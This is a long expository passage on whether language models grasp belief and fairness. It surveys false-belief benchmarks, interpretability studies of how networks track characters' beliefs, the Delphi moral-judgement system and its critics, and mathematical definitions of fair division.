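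All these models had read far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, so people probably rely on something besides word statistics, such as dealing with other people or some inborn structure. Text alone could still be enough, since these models are small by current standards. Trott and colleagues deliberately left out the leading commercial models because companies disclose so little about training that nobody could attribute a good score to language statistics. The models that would test the question cleanly are therefore weak, and the stronger ones have learned from post-training and other sources as well as from text.

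### When the user is the one who is wrong

Someone who has the concept of belief can report what another person thinks without agreeing with it. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, using a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks called KaBLE. They published results for 24 models in November 2025 as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells a chatbot that she believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction she believes they use. The correct answer is 10%, since she has just said so. Zou says the model will instead respond with a request for clarification and an explanation that the 10% figure is a myth.

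GPT-4o acknowledged a user's belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but 64.4% of the time when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the figure fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user spoke in the first person.

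These models have less trouble with other people's false beliefs than with false beliefs stated in the first person. When the sentence began "Mary believes that" instead of "I believe that", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% for false beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study covering 15 models, reported 80.7% accuracy on third-person beliefs and 54.4% on first-person beliefs. If the models did not properly distinguish what someone believes from what is true, they should have the same trouble with both. A model that can say what Mary wrongly believes has some way of separating her belief from the facts, so something about the word "I" must be causing the errors.

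The most likely explanation is a habit from post-training, in which people often reward a model for correcting users. The question is also odd, because people rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a model might reasonably think the user is asking whether the belief is true. The first reading has more support for models older than GPT-4o, because their accuracy on third-person beliefs fell by 15.5%.

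Zou concludes that the models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to, and is surprised that reasoning models have the problem too. A trained habit of correcting people could also explain the failure, even in reasoning models, since a model can reason for a long time about how best to correct someone. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the same questions to models that have not yet had post-training, or by having the user first explain that she wants her opinions recorded, right or wrong. If the gap then closed, the models already had the distinction between belief and fact. Under either explanation, the failure would matter to a psychiatrist, who may need to record a patient's false belief rather than argue with it.

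GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are now several generations old. A single change in post-training can add or remove a tendency like this, so we can't predict from R1's 14.4% how a current model would do.

### Acting on what a teammate knows

A person who understands that David is mistaken can decide whether to tell him, as well as answer questions about him. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, used a game to test 28 models released since May 2024 on this kind of decision. The model plays with a teammate, B, against two opponents. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. It is then told who will have to name the contents of a container, and it may tell someone something, ask someone something or pass. A right answer gains the team one point, while telling or asking loses it half a point.

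Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and an opponent then swaps the apple for a ball. If B has to say what is in the bag, the model should tell her, which gains half a point overall. If B had stayed and seen the swap, telling her would waste half a point. If another opponent who missed the swap has to answer, the model should pass or lie.

Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act at once, without writing out any reasoning. The most recent models matched people in judging what a teammate knew. Adding irrelevant events to the stories had little consistent effect on their accuracy, but adding changes in what B believed lowered it. For example, someone might move the apple out while B was away, making her belief false, and then put it back, making it true again. A model that matched words to a familiar kind of story would probably lose as much accuracy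 from the extra length, so this is fairly good evidence that the models were tracking beliefs.

Ackerman then compared six models' answers with their actions. The models were right 99.7% of the time when asked what the teammate thought was in the container, but only 64.3% of the time when they had to act on whether her belief was true or false, where chance was 50%. Accuracy rose to 97.4% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed. So the models could apply the rules, and their difficulty was mainly in turning the story into beliefs they could act on. Many of the errors consisted of telling the teammate what she already knew, but a bias towards sharing information was not the main cause, because the version with the list kept the same rules and the same opportunity to share.

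One task tested whether a model recognises its own ignorance. The model leaves the room while others stay behind, and then has to name the contents of a container. It should ask its teammate, because someone may have changed the contents in its absence. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance, and newer models were no better than older ones. Asking the models directly whether they knew the contents hardly helped; they averaged 61.5%. Children seem to master a similar skill only after the age of five. The models may fail because narrators normally report everything that matters in a story, so text gives a learner little reason to suspect unmentioned events.

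When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect at judging what others knew, and several recent ones also reached human level at recognising their own ignorance. They often copied out parts of the story and updated each player's knowledge step by step. People can also use pencil and paper, so this should count as using the concept of belief, though not as quickly and effortlessly as people do with David and his wine. The human comparison is weak because it rests on ten volunteers from online groups about AI alignment, and Ackerman uses it only to show that the tasks are clear and possible.

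### Outguessing an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of the same ability in two repeated games, with 251 people and 2,099 runs of several models. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk. The employer, a program that adapted to the player's choices, chose whether to inspect. The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters in place of the three words because models tend to choose some of the words more than others. The program played this game at one of three levels, ranging from not reasoning about the player at all to allowing for the player's reasoning about the program.

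GPT-5 earned about as much as people in the first game and clearly more in the second. As the rock-paper-scissors program became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. The older DeepSeek model lost badly to the most sophisticated version of the program.

To find out how the players were choosing, the team fitted several formulas to their moves. In the employee game, the formula that best fit both people and GPT-5 was one in which a player predicts the employer's moves and allows for how her own choices affect what the employer expects. This suggests that people and GPT-5 may choose this way, but a formula can fit a series of moves without describing what produced them. When run on its own, this formula also switched between working and shirking noticeably less often than GPT-5 did.

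The study also gives a reason not to read too much into scores. When the team asked other models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, all of them earned more. This included Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were right less than half the time, worse than a coin toss. Groups that switched more between working and shirking also tended to earn more. Some of the gain may therefore have come from becoming harder to predict, which does not require a better idea of what the employer believes. The human players thought they were facing another person, but their opponent was a program with a regular pattern, which a player can learn without attributing a belief to anyone.

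### Right answers with wrong beliefs behind them

Some researchers have stopped relying on final answers and instead ask models to write out what each character believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) does this with 895 short stories and 22,343 statements, most of them about what a character believes. In its example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but it also lists Bob as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to believe this, because he didn't see her move the ball.

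The researchers found real cases like this, in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but said that a character knew about something that happened while he was away. The models also ranked differently on the two tasks. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, came second at listing beliefs but last at answering the questions, with 54%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at listing beliefs, with an F1 score of 61.6 out of 100. F1 is high only if a model lists most of the beliefs in the reference list and few others. A language model wrote the reference lists, after the team had checked its work against human annotations of 21 other stories, and a second language model judged which beliefs matched. When the team replaced the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking hardly changed. The score of 61.6 therefore does not show that the model misses four beliefs in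 ten. Writing out every belief in a story is also an unusual task, and people who follow the story easily might do it badly.

The second part of the test gave the models the beliefs and had them label each one in seven ways. The best overall accuracy was 86%, but this somewhat overstates the models' ability, because always giving the most common answer would score over 91% on one of the seven labels. The models scored much lower, between 56% and 75%, when labelling whether a belief was private, shared or public. This weakness matters more than the overall accuracy because the false-belief task is also about who has access to a piece of information.

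Models also have trouble with beliefs that change over time. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, generated conversations in which someone changes his mind. Alex, for example, assumes that he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that booking requires 24 hours' notice. Six fairly old models identified the character's current belief 63.9% of the time but his earlier belief only 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

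The researchers compare this to the way recent information crowds out older information in human memory. Another possible explanation is that once Alex has learned the policy, his belief matches the facts, so a model could answer the question about his current belief by stating the policy, without tracking what he believes. Only the question about his earlier belief requires the model to distinguish what he thought from what was true. A human comparison group would help to decide between these explanations, but the study did not include one.

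### Whether the tests are valid for models

A psychologist who gives a child the false-belief task can assume that the child has not read hundreds of versions of it. A language model may have, so a task that measures understanding in children may measure something else in models. Mancoridis and colleagues made the same point about exams in general.

Some critics go further. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued in 2025 that many evaluations confuse doing well on a task with having the ability behind it. In a position paper the same year, *Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models*, Matthew Riemer and colleagues found that models did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a repeated game, as Ackerman reports. The false-belief task has critics even as a test for children. In 2000, Paul Bloom and Tim German gave two reasons for abandoning it, and Trott and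 colleagues accept that it probably draws on abilities besides reasoning about minds.

Testing a model on new stories rules out memorised wording, but the model may still have learned the plot, since a new story about wine has the same plot as an old one about a marble. Ackerman's game is harder to dismiss because it requires an action and its format is unfamiliar. He also searched a collection of web text to check that models were unlikely to have been trained on anything like it.

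The objection also applies to failures. In 2025, Pi and colleagues examined models' errors on Ullman's altered stories. Many errors came from failing to infer that a person can see through a transparent bag, and they disappeared when the story said so. A model that makes this mistake lacks some knowledge about bags, but it may still have learned that what someone sees affects what she believes. Critics who treat Ullman's results as proof that models have no concept of belief therefore assume that the answer to a story reveals the ability behind it, an assumption they reject in Kosinski's case.

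A single score on one kind of story is weak evidence either way, but comparisons within a study can still be informative. Ackerman learned more from the difference between 99.7% and 64.3% than from either number, and the difference between results for "Mary believes" and "I believe" is more informative about KaBLE than its headline result.

### Telling a concept from a set of shortcuts

A model with the concept of belief should not only predict where David will look for the wine, but also work out what he would tell a guest who asked for it, whether he would be surprised to find it in the fridge, whether it is worth Marta telling him where it is, and whether he is lying when he says it is in the garage. All five answers depend on where he believes the wine is.

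Suppose a model gets each of the five kinds of question right 90% of the time. If it uses a separate shortcut for each kind, and the shortcuts fail independently, it will get all five right in about 59% of stories (0.9⁵). If one record of David's belief determines all five answers, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and the model could get all five right in close to 90% of stories. Two models with the same average score could therefore differ greatly in how often they get all five right.

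Right answers might also cluster because some stories are easier. A better test would change one detail and see whether all the answers change with it. David might see Marta through the kitchen window, get a text message from her, or find a note in a language he cannot read. The first two should change every answer and the third should change none. If a model went wrong because it did not know some ordinary fact, such as that people can see through windows, supplying the fact should correct all five answers. If the model relied on separate shortcuts, supplying the fact would probably correct only some answers.

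If a model passed with many unfamiliar combinations of this kind, and could also use the result to decide what to do, it would be very hard to argue that it was relying on shortcuts about hidden objects. None of these studies has run quite this test, although Ackerman's comes close. If one record of David's belief does determine all five answers, some part of the network's activity should encode it, and changing that activity should change all five. Researchers can check both predictions with probes and interventions.

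## Belief: what is found inside trained networks

Behavioural tests struggle to show whether a model keeps a single record of David's belief or relies on a set of shortcuts, so researchers have also looked inside the networks. Nobody builds a feature for what a character believes into a language model. If the model has developed one in training, and changing it changes the model's answers, it is harder to argue that the model merely associates words.

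Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training a language model to predict text does not rule out its having beliefs, because the goal of training does not settle how a system reaches that goal. Evolution favoured whoever left the most descendants, yet people keep track of what is true, at least some of the time.

### Reading a belief and changing it

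*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looks inside Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for a record of what a character believes. In one of the stories used, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave the model the story followed by a statement about what was in the pitcher. They trained one set of probes to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor would think it was true.

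The probes read the activity of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not detect what Noor would think, but those on a small group in the middle layers were right over 80% of the time. A probe with information only about whether Noor saw the swap, or only about which milk is in the pitcher, would be right 50% of the time, so the model had combined the two.

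Decoding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating successful decoding, which is only a correlation, as evidence of control. A probe can also pick up the wrong property. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to read whether a model took a statement to be true. The test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

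Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the activity as well. Before the change, Mistral answered questions about false beliefs correctly only 33% of the time, worse than guessing between the two options, because it tended to report the facts. The team pushed selected heads in the direction that the probes associated with a false statement that Noor believes. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while random pushes made no difference. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, but the model had not simply exchanged one bias for another, since it answered both versions of a story correctly 58% of the time, up from 31%.

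That is roughly what happened in a second model, DeepSeek 7B. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories in which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The directions also partly carried over to questions about what a character would do next, where they raised Mistral's accuracy in false-belief stories from 30% to 40%. So the directions affect the answers, at least in Mistral, but the experiment does not show how the model works out what Noor believes.

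### Looking up what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace the whole procedure, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, it does so in four steps:

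1. It marks each item by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a mark for the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get a mark for the second.
2. It copies the marks of the character and the object to the drink. The activity at the word "coffee" now records "second character, second object", next to the drink's own mark, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model brings their marks to the end of the question. Attention heads find the earlier word with the matching pair of marks and fetch "second drink" from it.
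4. The model uses "second drink" to search again, and this time it fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. A head compares the end of the question with every earlier word s and gives that word a weight proportional to

exp(q·k_s/√d)

where q is a list of d numbers computed from the activity at the end of the question and k_s is a similar list computed from the activity at word s. The better the marks match, the larger q·k_s is. If the exponent were 5 for "coffee" and 0 for "beer", and no other word mattered, "coffee" would get e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or about 99% of the weight.

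The team tested this account by copying activity from one run of the model into another. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The team copied the activity at the end of this story's question into the same place in the original run. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the original answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases they tried. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The four steps predict this result. The answer to the second story is its first drink, so the copied activity carries the mark "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. An account based on word association gives no reason to expect "beer".

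Another version of the story adds that one character can observe the other's actions. If Carla can see Bob, she should also know what is in the bottle. The model seems to perform a further lookback in this version, from the question to the sentence about who can see whom. When the team copied in activity from a story where the character could see, the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. Copying the activity at the sentence alone worked only up to layer 23, and at the question alone only after layer 31. Between those layers they had to copy both, as one would expect if a mark in the question has to match a mark in the sentence. The model probably then fetches the mark of the character who was seen, though this is less certain.

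SymbolicToM, the program with hand-built belief graphs, updates a graph for each character after every event. Llama seems to work out a character's belief only when asked about it, by looking back at who saw what. Nobody designed Llama's procedure, although the transformer's designers built in attention.

The result is limited evidence that Llama has learned the concept of belief. The prompt included the rule that characters form beliefs only by doing something themselves or seeing it done, so the experiment shows how Llama applies this rule, not that it learned the rule from text. The four steps would also answer a purely factual question, such as what Carla put in the cup. Only the lookback to the sentence about seeing has much to do with belief, and even there the characters are ignorant rather than mistaken.

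Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same steps in stories like Noor's, where characters have false beliefs, but the marks lay along different directions of the model's activity in the two sets of stories. Llama may therefore have several copies of one procedure, each for a different kind of story.

### A slot for the value and a router for the point of view

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models handle beliefs that conflict with the facts. Their example is "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." A capable model says "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. The experiments suggest that the model separates the two by routing over a shared value slot, rather than by storing "blue" with a tag marking it as a belief and "red" with a tag marking it as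 a fact.

The basic experiment is a swap. Suppose one text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, and a second text, the donor, says that she believes it is red. Let h be the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one point in the text. The researchers replace a small part of it:

h_new = P h_donor + (I − P) h_original

P picks out a few directions of activity, eight in some of the experiments, and I − P keeps everything else as it was. Only the choice of directions is fitted to data; the model stays unchanged. With the right directions, the model answers "red" when asked what Anna thinks, although the text it was given says "blue". These directions therefore control the colour, and Steele and colleagues call them the value slot.

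They then fitted the directions on questions about belief and used them on questions about reality. If the slot held a tag as well as a colour, the swap should have worked much less well on the questions about reality. The paper reports that the swap kept 89–95% of its effect, and the same was true in reverse. OLMo-2, one of the three model families, averaged slightly less, at 87%. Random directions had about 3% of the effect. Replacing colours with materials made no real difference.

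So the slot has no tag for belief or reality. Yet a probe trained on one model's activity at the colour word could be used to distinguish perfectly between colours from the belief clause and colours from the reality clause. The activity contained that information, but not in the part that controlled the answer. Someone who had used only the probe could easily have concluded that the model tags each colour to keep belief and reality apart.

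The team found the separation at the end of the question, in what they call a router. Suppose the model is asked to complete "The cup is", which it normally does with the real colour, red. The donor is now a text about something else, say that Tom believes a hat is green. The researchers copied a few fitted directions from the end of the donor text to the end of the question. The model would answer "green" if these directions carried a colour, and "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is, if they carried a point of view. It gave the colour Anna believes every time. A second router made questions about belief return the real colour. Using the wrong router recovered at most 28% of the effect, just under the 30% limit the team had set before testing the second and third model families.

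A model can fill the slot with a belief the text states, as in the example with Anna, or with one it has to work out. For example, if Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, the model has to work out that Carol thinks the cup is blue. In models without post-training, directions fitted on one kind of story kept 74–97% of their effect on the other kind. In one post-trained model, they kept 89% when transferred one way but only 47% the other way.

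Changing which painter Carol saw flipped the model's answer about 99% of the time. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a clause about who saw what left at least 95% of answers unchanged. The 99% figure is a behavioural result, because the researchers changed the story, not the network's activity. A model could always answer correctly by finding the name after "sees" and giving the colour that person painted. This rule is more than word association, but someone could follow it without understanding that people believe what they see.

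Much of this evidence comes from models that had not yet had post-training. No one had rated their answers about what people think, so the slot and the router must have formed while the models learned to predict text. By Buckner's standard this would count as learning from experience, because attention works on any kind of text and has nothing about minds built into it.

It is less clear whether the models learned something specific to belief. A companion paper by the same team, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports that models use the same slot and a shared router for what is true in a story, in a picture, at another time or in a hypothetical case. The models may have learned a general way of answering "according to whom, or when?", with belief as one instance. People might do something similar, but they also know that Anna, unlike a picture of the cup, can be surprised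 by the cup's real colour.

### When the ability appears

Steele and colleagues found that models with about 3 billion parameters failed the story about Carol, often by naming whichever colour came last, while models with about 7 billion solved it whatever the order. Trott and colleagues had found a more gradual improvement with size. Part of the difference between the two sizes comes from prompting, because a 3-billion-parameter model reached 87% after Steele's team showed it four worked examples. The examples did not help when a belief and the facts conflicted, because the model only learned to answer according to the order of the clauses. Handling such conflicts is therefore the better candidate for an ability that small models lack.

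Prompting matters even more when one belief is about another. Suppose Ben thinks the cup is blue, and Anna knows it is red. What does Anna think Ben thinks? A 7-billion-parameter model answered 9% of such questions correctly without post-training and 94% with it. But the model without post-training was almost perfect when prompted to work out Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it. Post-training seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

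*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside other models, supports this with a different kind of evidence. The paper reports two separate groups of attention heads that handle beliefs and develop gradually during training on text. When the two groups are poorly coordinated, the models make errors like those people make when their own knowledge biases their judgement of what someone else thinks, or the reverse.

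### Whether the fitted directions are the model's own

A researcher who searches thousands of dimensions for directions that change a model's answer may find some that the model does not ordinarily use. Geiger and colleagues argue more generally that the more freedom someone has in matching a system's states to the steps of a computation, the more representations she can claim to find. Bishop's counter is an extreme case, because it ran through the same states as a robot once someone had chosen the right matching.

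As precautions, Steele and colleagues allowed only simple linear directions and compared them with random ones. They also point to results they had not fitted the directions to produce, such as the effect of belief directions on questions about reality. Their best control removes the router during an ordinary run, with no donor text. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the other router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions did almost nothing. These results would be hard to explain if the model did not normally rely on the routers.

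One control failed in the Qwen models. Applying the belief router to a question already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers. The researchers think the donor texts caused this by leaving the model in a slightly unusual state. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models also met the team's standard for answering the belief and reality questions in only one of five sets, while the 14-billion-parameter version met it every time. Even so, transfer between the two kinds of question in the 7-billion-parameter models stayed at 81–92% in all five sets.

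The larger limitation is that the stories follow a few short templates, nearly all the answers are colours, and none of the questions are about what a character will do. The design guards against the shortcuts that Ullman's altered tasks exposed, such as repeating the last colour mentioned. But the mechanism a model uses for short stories about painted cups may not be the one it uses for a novel.

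Damaging a network gives a different kind of evidence. Yuheng Wu and others, cited by Steele and colleagues, found in 2025 that disturbing a very small share of their parameters made language models worse at theory of mind. This suggests that the ability depends on a small part of the network. But damage to something more general, such as keeping track of word order, could have the same effect, so the result does not show that those parameters are specific to reasoning about minds.

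### Representing a belief and having one

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for when an internal state counts as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the truth, the state is mostly right.
- Coherence: it stays consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines sentences.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for different subjects.
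- Use: it guides what the model does.

These criteria are about a model's own beliefs, and having a belief is different from representing someone else's. A historian can explain that Ptolemy believed the sun went round the earth without believing it herself, and a dog may believe that its dinner is in the kitchen without any idea that others have beliefs. A model that outputs "blue" for Anna represents her belief. When it outputs "red" for reality, it repeats what the text gives as fact, which hardly shows that it believes anything about a cup. Having the concept of belief depends on being able to represent someone else's belief. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found meet the criteria.

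The criteria can also be applied usefully to whether a state tracks what a character believes. The evidence for use is good, because removing the router ruins the model's answers. Accuracy is high, at least in simple stories. Coherence is mostly untested. In one model the router worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" as well as "believes", but the templates do not cover what Anna doubts or does not believe, and the earlier probes failed on negation. Uniformity is the weakest point, since Prakash and colleagues found different directions in different sets of stories.

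### A test across questions

A more decisive experiment would use the five questions about David. Researchers could take an open model without post-training and fit a router on one simple question, where David thinks the wine is. They would then keep the fitted directions fixed and use them on all five questions, in stories written in ordinary prose by people who did not know the experiment's purpose.

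Suppose the researchers switch the model from David's point of view to that of Marta, who knows the wine is in the fridge. The model should answer that David will go to the fridge, send a guest there and not be surprised to find the bottles. It should also answer that there is no point in telling him where they are, and that he is lying if he says "the garage". Its answer about where the wine really is should stay the same. Removing the router should spoil all five answers but leave the model able to answer equally complicated questions that do not depend on anyone's point of view.

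If only the first answer changed, the router would only be completing one kind of sentence. If each question needed its own directions, the model would probably be relying on separate shortcuts, or on several partial records of what David believes. If all five answers changed together, it would be very hard to deny that the model uses a concept of belief internally. Repeating the test on copies of the model saved during training would show whether the five answers became linked gradually or all at once.

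## Fairness: learning a concept people disagree about

Researchers can mark a model's answer about where David thinks his wine is because that question has a right answer, but few questions about fairness have one. For fairness, they usually collect people's verdicts on many cases, train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. If the model does badly, it may not have learned what people mean by "fair", or people may disagree so much that no model could match them all.

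### Learning from verdicts

The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's verdicts on particular cases and looking for the pattern behind them. Delphi's designers used a neural network to find the pattern, so nobody had to write down a moral rule.

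The verdicts came from four existing datasets in which crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, had judged everyday actions. The combined collection holds 1.7 million judgements, including variations that the team generated automatically. For example, the team used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to generate "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer reversed.

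The network had already learned to predict text and then to answer common-sense questions. The team chose it because many moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts. For example, you have to know about electric shocks to judge whether to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. After about three days of further training on the judgements, Delphi could take a short description and return a label (good, bad or a matter of personal choice) and a few words such as "it's rude".

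Delphi's answers often depend on context. It labels killing a bear "it's wrong", killing a bear to save a child "it's okay", and killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong". It disagrees with the statement that we should not pay women and men equally.

Delphi scored 92.8% on cases outside its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. Delphi's score is the share of 1,000 verdicts that at least two of three crowdworkers rated plausible. Opposite verdicts on a contested case can both be plausible, so the score does not show that people agree with Delphi, or with one another, that often.

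A version trained on only 0.1% of the examples, about 1,700, reached 86.9% in an automatic test. The learning-theory bound required far more examples even for a fairly short rule, so the network had probably already learned most of what it needed from text.

The team also wrote 259 new situations, such as driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car, by adding details to simple ones. The added details always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but by the right amount only 74.5% of the time. Delphi could still make mistakes on unusual questions that people rarely get wrong, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

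In one test of fairness, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they were about poor or homeless people. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them, though Delphi still rejected statements about a few groups more often than others under the second wording.

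Rawls later argued that general principles should also correct people's verdicts, since a whole population can share a prejudice. The Delphi team tried this by combining the network with ten hand-written moral principles, such as "do not kill". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on questions users had written to trick Delphi, but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. This modestly supports the view that learning needs some built-in structure, at least for extreme cases that crowdworkers seldom discuss.

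### How consistent the verdicts are

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested an early version of Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's morals. Delphi rejected both the statement that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and the statement that such an action may be wrong. It also labelled 11 of 16 odd but harmless acts "wrong", such as covering a chicken Caesar salad in ketchup. People had rated these acts about 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

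Delphi's answers about harming someone for the greater good also look inconsistent, but may not be. It rejected every statement that such harm can be justified, but in the trolley problem it approved of diverting the trolley and not of pushing the man off the footbridge. Most of Railton's students gave the same two answers to the trolley problem, and Mikhail's moral grammar predicts them. Delphi seems to have learned a pattern that people follow but cannot state.

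The ketchup verdicts are harder to excuse. Someone who has the concept of unfairness knows that it differs from rudeness, bad taste and imprudence. Delphi's training data mixed these together, and labels such as "good" and "bad" do little to teach a network the difference. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) points out that Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible advice but hardly a moral judgement.

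### Averaging people's opinions

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project of learning morality from people's average opinion. They compare it to a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close to the true weight. Moral opinions, they argue, have no such fact for their average to approach, so the average only records what a certain group thought at a certain time. For example, hostility towards Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a system that learned from a survey there could present that hostility as morality.

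Delphi's designers reply that the system is descriptive, in that it predicts what people would say, whether or not they are right. They acknowledge that its judgements come mainly from educated white Americans, and say that it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Talat and colleagues had already rejected the descriptive defence when the first version came out. They argued that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its designers intend.

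The critics are right about the wording. "It's wrong" endorses an opinion that "Most of these annotators would call it wrong" would only report. But rewording the output would largely answer this complaint without changing what the network has learned. To show that it had acquired the concept of fairness, a machine would only need to describe well how people use the word. Delphi's more serious problem is that it gives a single verdict even when people are divided, so it describes their views badly.

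According to Fraser and colleagues, an early version of Delphi called abortion murder and a later version called it acceptable. In a 2021 poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most. Either verdict therefore misrepresents the views of a large part of the population.

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi mostly mirrors its annotators' views. Its answers give more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, as young, educated, liberal Americans tend to do. The evidence is indirect because nobody had recorded the annotators' politics, so the researchers inferred them from surveys of crowdworkers in general. Delphi also departed from the expected profile when it was tested on five stories about acts that disgust people but harm no one, such as a family eating its dog after a car has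 killed it. It classified all five acts as wrong, whereas people who judge mainly by harm usually don't.

Averaging can also produce views that nobody holds. Suppose three annotators consider whether it was fair for Ann to get the biggest slice of cake:

| | Ann did more of the work | Whoever does more should get more | Ann's bigger slice was fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | yes | yes | yes |
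| Second annotator | yes | no | no |
| Third annotator | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers contradict one another even though each annotator's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A network trained on the majority's answers would learn that Ann did more, that people who do more deserve more, and that giving her more was unfair. The same problem could explain some of Delphi's contradictions, although many of them probably come from its sensitivity to wording.

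The averaging is not an unavoidable part of learning from verdicts. Delphi's training minimises a quantity of the form

−Σ log p(j | s)

where s is a situation, j is an annotator's judgement of it and p is the probability that the network gives that judgement. If 70 of 100 annotators call a division fair and the other 30 call it unfair, this sum is lowest when the network gives "fair" a probability of 0.7. So the method can learn how opinion divides, provided the training data keeps the conflicting labels. The division disappears if someone merges the labels beforehand, or if the system reports only its most probable answer.

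### Exact definitions of a fair division

Delphi's verdicts cover all of everyday morality, so it is hard to say exactly what it has learned about fairness. Mathematicians who study how to divide things have several precise definitions of fairness, which Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used in *Fair Like Us?* to compare language models with people.

In one of their examples, you are one of four pirates who have found ten items of treasure, worth $236 to you in total. You receive a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30, so your share is worth $73. The other pirates may value the same items differently.

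A division among n people is proportional if each of them gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation. A quarter of 236 is 59, so your 73 is more than enough. We don't know who has the other items, but suppose one pirate has the diamond, the radio and the silver brick. You value these at 38, 32 and 4, so his share is worth 74 to you. You would rather have his share than your own, so the division is not envy-free.

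If v(S) is the value you put on a set of items S, A is your share and M is the whole treasure, the two conditions for you are

proportional: v(A) ≥ v(M)/n

envy-free: v(A) ≥ v(B) for every other person's share B

Being envy-free is a stricter condition than having at least a quarter. If your share is worth at least as much to you as each of the four shares, then four times its value is at least the value of the whole treasure, so you have at least a quarter. But you can have at least a quarter and still envy someone, as with your 73.

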